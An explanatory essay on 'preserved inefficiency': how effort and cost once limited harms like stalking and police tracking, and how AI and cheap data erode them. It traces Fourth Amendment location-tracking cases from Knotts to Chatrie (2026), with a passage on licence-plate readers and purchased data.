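# Preserved inefficiency as a safeguard when AI makes costly harms cheap

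## How cost and effort protect people without a written rule

Preserved inefficiency is a cost, delay or manual step that a law or institution keeps because it protects someone, even though technology could remove it. Legislatures, courts and engineers have kept such steps on purpose, but more often nobody chose them. Many harmful acts were rare because they took effort, and people came to rely on that effort as protection without noticing.

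For example, no general rule of American law stops a man who sees a child in a park from finding out who the child is. Until recently he had to ask around or compare photographs by hand, and few people took the trouble. A phone with face recognition can now identify the child in seconds. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), the law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle imagined a predator who identifies a child walking home from school, calls the child and the parent by name, and says that the parent is in hospital. Anyone could already have told that lie, but the names used to be hard to get.

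Friction is any cost, delay or effort that makes something harder to do. Marginal cost is the cost of doing it to one more person. A face-recognition system may cost millions to build, but each additional search costs almost nothing. It has also become cheaper to track each additional person's movements and, with AI, to identify each additional anonymous writer.

Friction can protect people in four ways. (This is the reference's own working list, not an established one.) It can raise the price of an act, as a fee per page does at a records office. It can cap the volume, since a detective can follow only one person at a time whatever the client pays. It can impose a delay, which spoils an act that depends on speed. And it can require the help of another person, who can notice what is happening and refuse. A clerk who fetches four hundred files for one visitor will probably ask why. A change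 can remove one of these protections and leave another in place. If an office puts its files online for a fee, visitors still have to pay, but no clerk has to fetch the files.

### A model of cost and harm

The usual starting point is the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Offenders need no special psychology on this view. Their benefits and costs differ from other people's. The reasoning also covers acts that no law forbids, where the penalty is zero and only the effort remains. An actor harms a target when

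g > c + pF

where g is the gain from that target, c is the cost of acting, F is the penalty and p is the probability of having to pay it.

Suppose an actor could harm any of one million people without penalty, and that the gain from harming each person follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $5, so small gains are common and large ones very rare. The share of people whose harm would gain the actor more than c dollars is e^(−c/5). The actor would therefore harm about 45 people if each harm cost $50, and about 819,000 if it cost $1.

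| Cost per target | People harmed | Average gain per person harmed | Actor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 45 | $55 | $227 |
| $20 | 18,300 | $25 | $92,000 |
| $10 | 135,000 | $15 | $677,000 |
| $5 | 368,000 | $10 | $1.8 million |
| $1 | 819,000 | $6 | $4.1 million |

When the cost falls from $50 to $1, the number of victims rises by a factor of about 18,000, and the kind of victim changes too. At $50 the actor targets only people who are unusually valuable to him, such as someone rich or famous, a witness, or a former partner in hiding. Such people often know they are at risk and can take precautions. At $1, more than 99.99 per cent of the victims are people whom nobody would have targeted at $50, and who have no particular enemy and no reason to expect one.

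The last column also matters because the prospect of a low marginal cost gives actors a reason to fund the technology that lowers it. Nobody sets up a business to earn $227, but for $4 million an actor would happily spend $1 million on software first.

To replace the lost effort, a penalty would have to add $49 to the expected cost of each act. If the authorities catch one act in a thousand, the penalty for each act they catch must be $49,000 to bring the number of victims back to 45. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the chance of conviction deters more than a change in the punishment. If they are right, a very large but rarely imposed fine is a poor substitute for effort that everybody has to make.

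The four functions affect different parts of the model. A higher price raises c. A cap on volume limits harm regardless of the gain. An actor limited to 1,000 acts harms at most 1,000 people, though ten such actors can harm 10,000. Delay reduces g, but it does little unless the gain disappears with time, as it does for the man in the park once the child has gone home. If waiting halves every gain while the cost stays at $1, the actor still harms about 670,000 people. If a human witness unpredictably refuses nine requests in ten, the actor tries only where a tenth of the gain exceeds $1. That leaves 135,000 attempts, of which about 13,500 succeed. If the witness approves everything, the actor still harms 819,000 people.

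The exact numbers depend on the exponential curve, which is only an assumption. If every target were worth between $6 and $10, the actor would harm no one until the cost fell below $10, and everyone once it fell below $6. The model also holds gains fixed while actors multiply, and there is evidence against that. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use generative AI, found that people who already ran bots, romance scams and search-engine manipulation had adopted it, but there were signs of saturation. Profit per unit fell, which pushed the criminals towards even greater scale. If crowding cut the mean gain in the example from $5 to $1, the actor would harm about 368,000 people at a cost of $1 instead of 819,000, which is still thousands of times the original 45. The same study credits "whack-a-mole" policing, which looks futile because closed operations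 soon reopen, with adding enough cost to keep many schemes from growing.

### Surden: effort as an unwritten right

The fullest legal account of this kind of protection, Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), predates the current wave of AI. It distinguishes two kinds of physical or technical barrier: explicit barriers, such as fences, which people put up to keep others out, and latent barriers, which are by-products of the state of technology. Its main example of a latent barrier is the difficulty of finding sensitive information, such as social security numbers, in paper court files. A single case could produce hundreds or thousands of documents, so finding one number meant visiting the office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through thousands of pages. People did this occasionally, but not routinely and not for everyone's information.

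Surden then borrowed a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, under which a person has one kind of right when others have a duty not to do something to them. Surden argued that if the effort required stops people as reliably as a duty would, lawmakers should ask whether it has created something like a right, which he called a constraint-right. Legislators seldom forbid what hardly anyone can do, so the absence of a statute is weak evidence of whether they meant to leave people exposed.

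Barriers of this kind have an advantage over law because they prevent an act without anyone having to enforce them. A car with a built-in limiter at 100 miles per hour cannot go faster, even if the driver is willing to risk a fine and no police officer is watching. But the protection lasts only as long as the act remains expensive or difficult. When a new technology changes that, people lose the protection abruptly, as if a legislature had repealed a privacy statute, but with no vote and perhaps no debate. Surden's test case was radio-frequency identification, which uses small tags that transmit a product's identity by radio. If most goods had tags, a stranger with a reader could learn what was in a closed briefcase.

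Surden reduced the analysis to three questions: which cost the technology lowers, which unwanted acts that cost was limiting, and what else could limit them without restricting the technology's other uses. The last condition matters because the old barriers impeded useful acts as well as harmful ones. When court files were on paper, it was hard to find a litigant's social security number, but it was also hard for a reporter on deadline to compare one judge's sentences with another's. Surden therefore advised lawmakers to restrain the acts they know to be harmful and permit the rest, rather than simply rebuild the old barrier in law.

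Surden acknowledged that his framework also has a rhetorical use: a group that has lost the protection that effort provided can ask lawmakers to continue an old right instead of creating a new one. This is the weaker part of the case. Nobody decided how hard court files should be to search. The difficulty came from how they were stored, and benefiting from it does not by itself create an entitlement. Surden's method is good at identifying protections that are about to disappear, but it doesn't determine which ones a legislature should preserve, a question he left to public policy.

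### Ohm and Frankle: inefficiency by design

Ohm and Frankle, by contrast, started with engineers who had deliberately slowed their own systems. They define a desirably inefficient system as one that "fails to minimize the consumption of time, energy, or space" in solving a basic problem because it also solves an enhanced one. Success on the basic problem is mechanical, such as whether an email arrived intact, while success on the enhanced problem depends on human judgment or values, such as whether the email was spam. Requiring human judgment or values excludes ordinary trade-offs. For example, a large car that burns more fuel to carry more cargo trades one kind of efficiency for another, and no human value is at stake.

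The IEX stock exchange sends all its trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay stops high-frequency traders from spotting part of a large order on one exchange and trading on others before the rest of the order arrives. At least one version of Apple's iPhone software allowed four wrong passcodes without penalty, then imposed waits of one minute, five minutes, fifteen minutes twice and finally an hour. These waits take little of a forgetful owner's time but stop a thief from trying every combination. In the early 1990s, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a computer should solve a small puzzle before sending each email. If each puzzle took one second (an illustrative figure), someone who sends thirty emails a day would lose half a minute, while a spammer sending a million would need more than eleven days of computing.

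From such cases Ohm and Frankle drew four common features, which amount to conditions for using inefficiency well:

- The burden separates good uses from bad, usually because bad users repeat the act far more often.
- The design leaves no cheap way around the burden, which is why IEX used a physical cable that outsiders can inspect and not a line of software.
- The designers can adjust the amount.
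- The burden can work without a central authority. Any recipient can check that a sender has solved the puzzle, whereas a tax on email would need somebody to collect it.

They thought regulators should impose such burdens mainly where the harm is great and a gentle nudge would not be enough, and they called the idea no panacea. Their best-known proposal is a "server on Mars". A regulator would require anyone who offers face recognition to the public to delay each answer by, say, four minutes, as if the server were on Mars. The delay could grow to eight hours, for a server on Neptune, and people could still use the software to sort their holiday photographs. The delay helps protect a stranger passing in the street, but it does little when the harm doesn't depend on an immediate answer. A stalker who photographs a child would still have the child's name within eight hours.

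Their proposal for drones had a different problem. They suggested discouraging flights over crowded areas by making drones solve puzzles that drain the battery, but then pointed out that an operator could solve the puzzles on a laptop and send up the answers. A burden restrains an actor only if it uses up something the actor is short of. They gave the same warning about captchas, the tests websites use to tell people from programs, noting that the mental effort involved was scarce for machines only "for now".

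Ohm and Frankle limited their definition to digital systems and treated speed bumps and stop signs as analogues. Preserved inefficiency is a wider category that includes rules that retain a paper file, a typed request or a person's signature. These rules serve the same four functions.

### When AI does the tedious part

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ranks activities by friction on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers things that happen by default, level 1 things that are legal and easy, and level 2 things that are available but annoying. Higher levels include illegal activities and end with physically impossible ones. He claims that AI moves a great many activities from level 2 to level 1 or 0 at once, and that some of the annoyance was "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements depended on it.

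For example, when applying for a job took an evening, an employer could advertise a post and read the applications that came in. Mowshowitz wrote that in software, applications prepared with AI now flood the public portals, so candidates have to find another route that still takes effort. The same could happen with lawsuits. Going to court is slow and expensive, so many claims that the law allows are not worth filing. If AI prepares the papers, threats to sue become credible and courts may not cope with the volume. AI will help defendants too, but Mowshowitz expects that to solve only part of the problem. These changes need no new law, so a regulator who looks only at what is permitted can miss them.

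Law enforcement can also become cheaper for the state. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, observed that machines could already detect some offences, identify the offender and impose the punishment. They argued for keeping some inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents, which use tools and take actions to carry out tasks with many steps. Enforcement has always been partial because human capacity is limited. If agents work faster and at greater scale than any enforcement agency, they could find and penalise even the most trivial infraction, and could make civil disobedience against an unjust law impossible. Victims of crime would see the matter differently, since limited capacity also leaves burglaries unsolved. The case for inefficiency is strongest for petty offences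 and bad laws.

When new friction has to replace old, Mowshowitz prefers a charge to a delay, because someone receives the money, whereas the lost time is simply wasted. Ohm and Frankle accept that waste where a charge would need a central collector, even though it is considerable (they cite an estimate that captchas consumed 150,000 hours of human time a day). Both positions seem right in the circumstances they address. A charge is also weak as protection because it does not stop anyone who can afford it.

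### Protective friction and sludge

The first of Mowshowitz's principles is that friction is bad by default, and most people's experience supports him. They meet it as a form, a queue or an unanswered phone line between them and something they are owed. This is commonly called sludge, or administrative burden when a public agency is responsible. Sludge is the main objection to preserving inefficiency, and the model shows how strong that objection is. Suppose a company owes refunds to a million people, the refunds follow the same distribution with a mean of $5, and people claim only when the refund is worth more than the effort of claiming it. If claiming takes $1 worth of effort, 181,000 people give up. If it takes $50 worth, only 45 people claim their refunds.

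The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, so good friction can't be distinguished from bad by the amount of effort involved. Friction is protective when it slows one person's act against another and protects the person who would be harmed, as the wait after a wrong passcode protects a phone's owner from a thief. It is sludge when it slows people in getting what they are owed and protects the budget or convenience of whoever owes it, as a refund form does for a company.

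Some friction both protects people and obstructs them. An annoying returns desk deters honest customers, but Mowshowitz noted that it also lets a shop assume that most people who bother to come have a genuine complaint. The cost of a lawsuit protects people from baseless claims but also keeps others from pursuing valid ones. In these cases the test has to be applied to each group separately, and the answer depends on how many people are in each.

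Friction that lawmakers introduce to protect people can also end up working against them. In *The American Advantage*, Gross (1987) compared American courts with the quicker and cheaper German ones and questioned whether efficiency is a good measure of a legal system, though he admitted that his own arguments did not entirely convince him. His description of criminal trials gives a reason for doubt. Exclusionary rules of evidence and questioning by both sides protect the accused by slowing the state down, but they also make trials so expensive that American courts could not hold them in any substantial fraction of cases. Gross wrote that, by most estimates, plea bargains produced ninety per cent or more of American convictions. Most American defendants therefore bargained away the protections of a trial. In Germany, a major criminal trial took one day on average, and all serious cases went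 to trial.

Even friction that passes the test has drawbacks, and these may fall on people it isn't aimed at. In academic peer review, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) warns that sophisticated participants may adapt to controls on AI use while ordinary ones still face false accusations and extra work. Similarly, a one-hour delay on face recognition wouldn't hinder a patient stalker, but it would make the software useless to a blind person who wants to know who has just come into the room.

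## Location tracking and the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment

Secretly following someone around a city takes a team of people, and for most of the twentieth century this requirement, rather than any statute, was the main thing that kept American police from doing it often. Satellite tracking and mobile phones removed that limit, and judges had to decide whether the Constitution should impose a legal one. They have worked on that question since 2010, most recently in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

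### Why following someone was not a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Officers generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A magistrate independent of the police must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must specifically describe what the officers may search. But if police conduct isn't legally a "search", officers don't need a warrant or even a reason for it.

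Courts once asked mainly whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a man's calls from a phone booth, the Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to any expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Critics have long complained that this test depends on the justices' own intuitions, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes. The test gave no protection to a person in the street. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a beeper (a small radio transmitter) in a container of chloroform and followed it by car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who looks. It added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police could ever watch any citizen around the clock.

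Two other rules narrowed the protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they hand to a business, such as the cheques they give a bank or the numbers they dial. Courts also judged police work one step at a time, which the law professor Orin Kerr called the sequential approach. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) gave the example of an officer who moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down. A court decides separately whether each act is a search. If no step is a search on its own, the steps together are not a search, however many there are.

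### Twenty-eight days of driving

Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of running a large cocaine business. They obtained a warrant to put a GPS device on his wife's Jeep, which he drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days the device reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, every seven seconds while the Jeep was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data helped connect Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

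Under the reasoning in *Knotts*, tracking any single trip was not a search. The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless reversed Jones's conviction in 2010, in a decision named for his co-defendant, Maynard. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but that the chance of a stranger seeing all of them for a month was "essentially nil". He also reasoned that the trips revealed more together than separately, because one trip reveals little about a person's habits. As precedent, he cited a Supreme Court decision about practical obscurity, the protection that public records have when they are scattered and hard to find.

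Kerr named this the mosaic theory on the day the decision came out. It holds that gathering many individually innocent facts about a person can be a search even though collecting any one of them is not. *A Shattered Looking Glass* describes the same idea as a reasonable expectation of privacy in a certain quantity of information, even without one in the individual pieces.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on trespass, since the officers had attached a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four, thought that the long monitoring itself was the search. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several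 vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. People therefore expected that the police would not do it, and for most offences could not. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He did not say exactly how long tracking could last before it became a search, but he held that four weeks was too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him about long-term tracking while also joining the trespass opinion, so five justices supported some version of the theory.

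Alito's account of the lost protection closely resembles Surden's. But Surden had advised legislators, who can choose which of the old barriers to restore, whereas a court has to base its answer on the meaning of "search" in the Fourth Amendment.

### The price of a tail

Alito gave no figures for the cost of surveillance, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated it in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They assumed that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and that following a suspect unnoticed takes five agents, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one in reserve. They counted only marginal costs, such as wages, fuel and service fees, and left out the price of equipment.

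| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car following a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
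| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS device is so cheap because it takes four agent-hours of work. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, so the cost hardly depends on how long it stays attached.

The old method also limited how many people the government could track. After the decision in *Jones*, the FBI said it had 3,000 GPS devices in use and would have to switch them off or get warrants. Following 3,000 people in the traditional way would have required 15,000 agents on duty at all times, and the Bureau had 13,785.

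Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb from these figures, that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. The rule fits the cases. Following a car with a beeper cost a bit more than a third of what following it with five cars cost, and the Court allowed it. Four weeks of GPS tracking cost about one three-hundredth of what the beeper did, and five justices objected. Bankston and Soltani admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary and offered cost as one yardstick among others.

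The rule works better as an explanation of why judges were alarmed than as a test they could apply. It compares each technique only with the previous generation, so three successive fivefold reductions would make tracking 125 times cheaper without triggering it. The "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones, also passes on cost alone, because two agents have to drive it around at $105 an hour. Yet it can follow a person into a building, and Bankston and Soltani pointed out that tracking inside a private space can be a search on other grounds. The rule also gives odd results for short periods. At their prices, two hours of covert pursuit by car would cost $550, while the minimum charge for phone tracking was $125 at AT&T, $100 at T-Mobile and $30 at Sprint. The police would therefore need a warrant to track a Sprint customer for two hours, but not a customer of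 AT&T or T-Mobile.

Comparing the cost of location tracking with the cost of physical surveillance doesn't work for records of past movements, because no amount of money would let an officer watch where someone went last month.

### Phones, and planes over Baltimore

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned past location records. Police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, without a warrant, of which masts his phone had used. The records located him about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that acquiring seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere and the companies keep records on everyone, so the police need not even decide in advance whom to follow. The Court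 also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because nobody who needs a phone really chooses to share its location. It expressly left open whether the police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) drew on a database of every available decision that cited *Carpenter*. Lower courts were then divided over whether to accept the mosaic theory.

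The largest test of the theory concerned aerial photography in Baltimore. In 2020 the city's police hired a contractor to fly planes overhead for up to about twelve hours a day and photograph about 90 per cent of the city every second. Each person appeared as a dot, too small to recognise, but an analyst could follow a dot backwards or forwards from a crime scene and match its route with street cameras and plate readers. Community activists sued. The city argued that the dots were anonymous and that every track broke off at nightfall. In 2021, after the city had ended the flights, the federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against it by eight votes to seven. The majority held that looking at the data was a search, because officers could work out who the dots were: the police kept the pictures for 45 days, and most people begin and end the day at home. The dissenting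 judges thought the tracking too brief and too crude to count as a search, and stressed how badly a city with so many murders needed help.

Under this ruling, records that do not identify anyone can still form a mosaic. The vote also suggests that *Carpenter* gave little guidance, since the fifteen judges applying it divided almost equally over a system that monitored nearly a whole city.

### Kerr's objections

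Kerr does not object to the aim. In an earlier article, he argued that courts have always practised what he calls equilibrium-adjustment. Judges tighten the rules when a new technology makes policing much easier and loosen them when one helps criminals, so that the balance of power stays roughly the same. Bankston and Soltani start from this idea. Kerr accepts that the mosaic theory attempts such an adjustment, but he thinks it a peculiar one, because courts would no longer analyse each investigative step on its own and would have to invent another unit of analysis.

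One difficulty is deciding how long police can track someone before they need a warrant. An officer needs to know this before he starts, and "somewhere short of four weeks" is too vague to guide him.

A court that counts surveillance in aggregate also has to decide which surveillance to count. Investigators tracked Jones with a GPS device, followed him in person, put a camera at the door of his nightclub and obtained four months of records from his phone company. The court must determine whether to add these together, and whether to include what another police force collected in a different investigation.

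Choosing a remedy is just as hard. Courts usually enforce the amendment by excluding evidence that an unlawful search produced. If 28 days of tracking is a search and one day is not, it is unclear whether a judge should exclude the evidence from all 28 days or only from the days after the tracking became a search. It is also not obvious how a warrant could describe with particularity a search that consists of combining many observations.

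Kerr expected courts to need many years to settle the questions the mosaic theory raises, by which time the technology would be obsolete. He also warned that constitutional rulings could discourage legislatures from writing better privacy statutes, and that judges are poor at estimating how likely people are to be observed. If the old rules had become too weak, he preferred that courts always treat certain investigative steps as searches, as the Court had done with the bugging of a phone booth in *Katz*.

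Judge David Sentelle, who disagreed with his colleagues in the *Maynard* case, raised a simpler objection. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that a person's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that the sum of any number of zeros "is also zero". This holds only if facts about a person add up like numbers, and much of what a list of places reveals comes from the relations between them. Ten sightings contain 45 pairs, and a pair may show what no single sighting does, for example that someone went to a clinic and then to a lawyer, or that two people who deny knowing each other keep arriving at the same house.

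Kerr's practical objections are harder to answer, and the theory's defenders have mostly tried to define where the line falls. Bankston and Soltani proposed their factor of ten partly because it rests on prices anyone can verify rather than guesses about what people expect. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes a paper in which he and legal and technical colleagues used machine learning to examine whether the theory has a scientific basis and at what point a mosaic appears. An early commentary from the Cato Institute conceded that Kerr's objections were forceful but argued that some such theory was necessary, because without it the amendment's guarantees would mean little once monitoring became easy.

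### Chatrie: two hours is enough

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had approached from the corner of a church, apparently talking on a phone, but they had no further leads. In June they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's data. Such a warrant orders a company to disclose whose phones were within a certain area at a certain time. Google's Location History feature, which more than 500 million people had switched on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

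Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. It then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of them, both inside and outside that area, and finally the names of three. One of the three, Okello Chatrie, asked the courts to exclude the evidence.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal too little to matter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, particularly when officers can choose which two hours to look at. She also rejected any threshold, noting that the wiretap in *Katz* captured only 18 minutes of talk and that an officer who opens a front door an inch and sees only a rug has still searched the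 house. She added that a time limit would invite evasion, and asked in a footnote whether a six-hour limit would let an officer request the hours from 6 a.m. to noon and then those from 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.

Kerr had raised these questions about where to draw lines and what to add together, and Kagan treated them as reasons to give protection from the first minute. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone location, because no court needs to count days if a single request is already a search. The result also takes the form Kerr recommended in 2012, in which a given step always counts as a search. But his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government and argued that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers.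 After the decision, Kerr remarked in *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that Americans may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

The concern behind the mosaic theory survives in the *Chatrie* opinion, but it has shifted from the file the police assembled, as in *Maynard*, to the database they can draw from. Kagan called the database "a virtual panopticon" and said that taking only a few hours of data from it did not make the intrusion smaller. Focusing on the database explains why even a small request needs a warrant, but it is in tension with the Court's 1984 statement that potential invasions of privacy, as opposed to actual ones, have never been searches.

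The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can be valid. The doubt arises because such a warrant names no suspect. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages were unlawful, because the police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a magistrate. The police had at first demanded the further data and names for all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

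### What a warrant puts back

A warrant requirement adds some delay and paperwork, but it does not make tracking as expensive as following a suspect with five cars. Its main contribution is that a magistrate sees the request and can refuse it. In Chatrie's case, the magistrate approved a process that left the later choices to the police, and a Google employee, rather than the magistrate, refused the police.

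Requiring a warrant also does little to limit the number of searches. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. To replace the limit that manpower used to set, a legislature would need something closer to the proposal in *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023), which would cap the number of searches and seizures that the police may carry out in a given period.

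A technical change ended geofence requests to Google. In July 2025 the company moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Other companies still hold similar data. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, which states in its privacy notice that it collects customers' precise location. The notice sets no specific limit on how long Starbucks may keep the data.

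### The dissents

Alito, who had written approvingly of practical protections in *Jones*, dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. His position is more consistent than it looks, because in 2012 he objected to long tracking but accepted short tracking, and the tracking in *Chatrie* covered only two hours around a credit union. He also thought users had a more real choice about sharing their location than in *Carpenter*, since only about a third of Google's account holders had switched Location History on and phones worked without it. Kagan answered that Google had prompted people repeatedly, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly", and had not told them how often it would record their position.

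His best argument concerns the line the majority drew instead. Bank records can reveal a person's doctors, politics and religion as fully as location records can, yet the police may still obtain them without a warrant. He asked which side of the line Amazon purchases, search histories and Venmo payments fall on, and the majority did not answer. Lower courts already disagree about whether police need a warrant to ask who searched for certain words. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, contrasts a 2023 Colorado ruling that required one with a 2025 Pennsylvania ruling that did not.

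Alito also complained that the decision would change nothing for Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective, so his conviction will probably stand. The Court ruled seven years after the robbery, and by then Google had redesigned its system and the procedure at issue no longer existed. Kerr had predicted such a delay. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepted *Carpenter*, agreed with Alito that Chatrie had disclosed his movements voluntarily.

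Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority because he considered the location record Chatrie's property, but he raised the hardest question about the majority's reasoning. He asked why tracking a man digitally for two hours is a search when an officer could follow him for two hours without conducting one. There may be no good answer if we consider Chatrie alone. The difference appears only across a population, because police can follow just a few people for two hours and must choose them beforehand, whereas the database let them follow anyone afterwards. A rule that protects everyone from easy surveillance will sometimes protect a bank robber from surveillance that would have been reasonable when officers had to follow him in person. The credit union staff Chatrie threatened with a gun are among those left worse off by such a rule.

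### Licence-plate readers

The mosaic theory still matters wherever the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a single observation. Cameras that read number plates are the obvious example, because they photograph cars on public roads, where *Knotts* found no reasonable expectation of privacy, and Kagan distinguished *Knotts* instead of overruling it. One photograph of a plate is almost certainly not a search, so thousands of them could be a search only because of their number.

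According to The Flaw, the company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month, stores the results in a searchable national database, and uses AI to alert officers within seconds. Because this tracking takes so little effort, it also leads to mistakes and abuse. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) describes an Arkansas couple whom police held at gunpoint, with their baby in the car, after a license plate reader wrongly flagged the car as stolen. It also reports that officers elsewhere have used such systems to stalk former partners.

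Courts have mostly sided with the police so far, but have left room to rule differently in the future. In 2020 the highest court of Massachusetts held that four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod recorded too little to amount to a search, but that using enough cameras in enough places would be one. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, after two residents sued over its network of more than 170 cameras, again because the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Baltimore case.

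The Supreme Court has not ruled on plate readers, and *Chatrie* supports arguments on both sides. The drivers can cite its rejection of any threshold and its warning about a database that lets police look up past movements. Its emphasis on phones that go into homes and doctors' surgeries helps the cities, since plate readers record only cars on the road.

### Purchased data, private watchers and inference

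The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so none of these rulings applies to a stalker, an employer or a private detective who tracks someone with a cheap device. Such tracking no longer takes the effort that once limited it, and the courts have not replaced that safeguard.

The government can also avoid the warrant requirement by buying location data. Many phone apps sell this data to brokers, who resell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data that anyone could buy, and that its staff had searched such data for Americans' phone locations. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to forbid such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not. *Chatrie* may narrow this gap. The Court said that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" phone location records, which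 would include buying them, but elsewhere it referred to officers who "demand" the information, which would not. Until a court chooses between these readings, agencies can buy location records without the warrant that police would need to demand them.

AI adds a problem that the doctrine is poorly suited to handle. Bankston and Soltani's figures included the cost of acquiring location data but not the cost of reading it. In 2005, somebody had to go through the 2,000 pages on Jones's Jeep and notice when he met his associates. That labour was also a protection, and AI removes it. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes "real-time crime centers" in American cities that combine camera feeds, plate readers and gunshot detectors, and are built around software that analyses the video. If the police hold each feed lawfully, the sequential approach gives courts no further step to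 examine when a program infers from the feeds where a person worships or whom she is seeing. *Chatrie* doesn't clearly help either, because it concerns how the police get data, not what they later deduce from it. The mosaic theory does address these inferences, since it counts analysis as well as collection. It may therefore be most useful where its unanswered questions about sums and remedies are most difficult.

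In early 2026 this gap became the subject of a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one of which barred mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He said AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at enormous scale. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway.

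Amodei was describing the mosaic theory, and the department's reply did not address his point. If buying the data is lawful and analysing it is not a search, the department can promise to obey the law and still do both. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement with the department, amended it in March to exclude deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Such a clause restores some friction, but it binds only the parties who signed it. They can amend it again without asking the people it protects, and an agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another supplier.

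## The ban on a searchable federal gun registry

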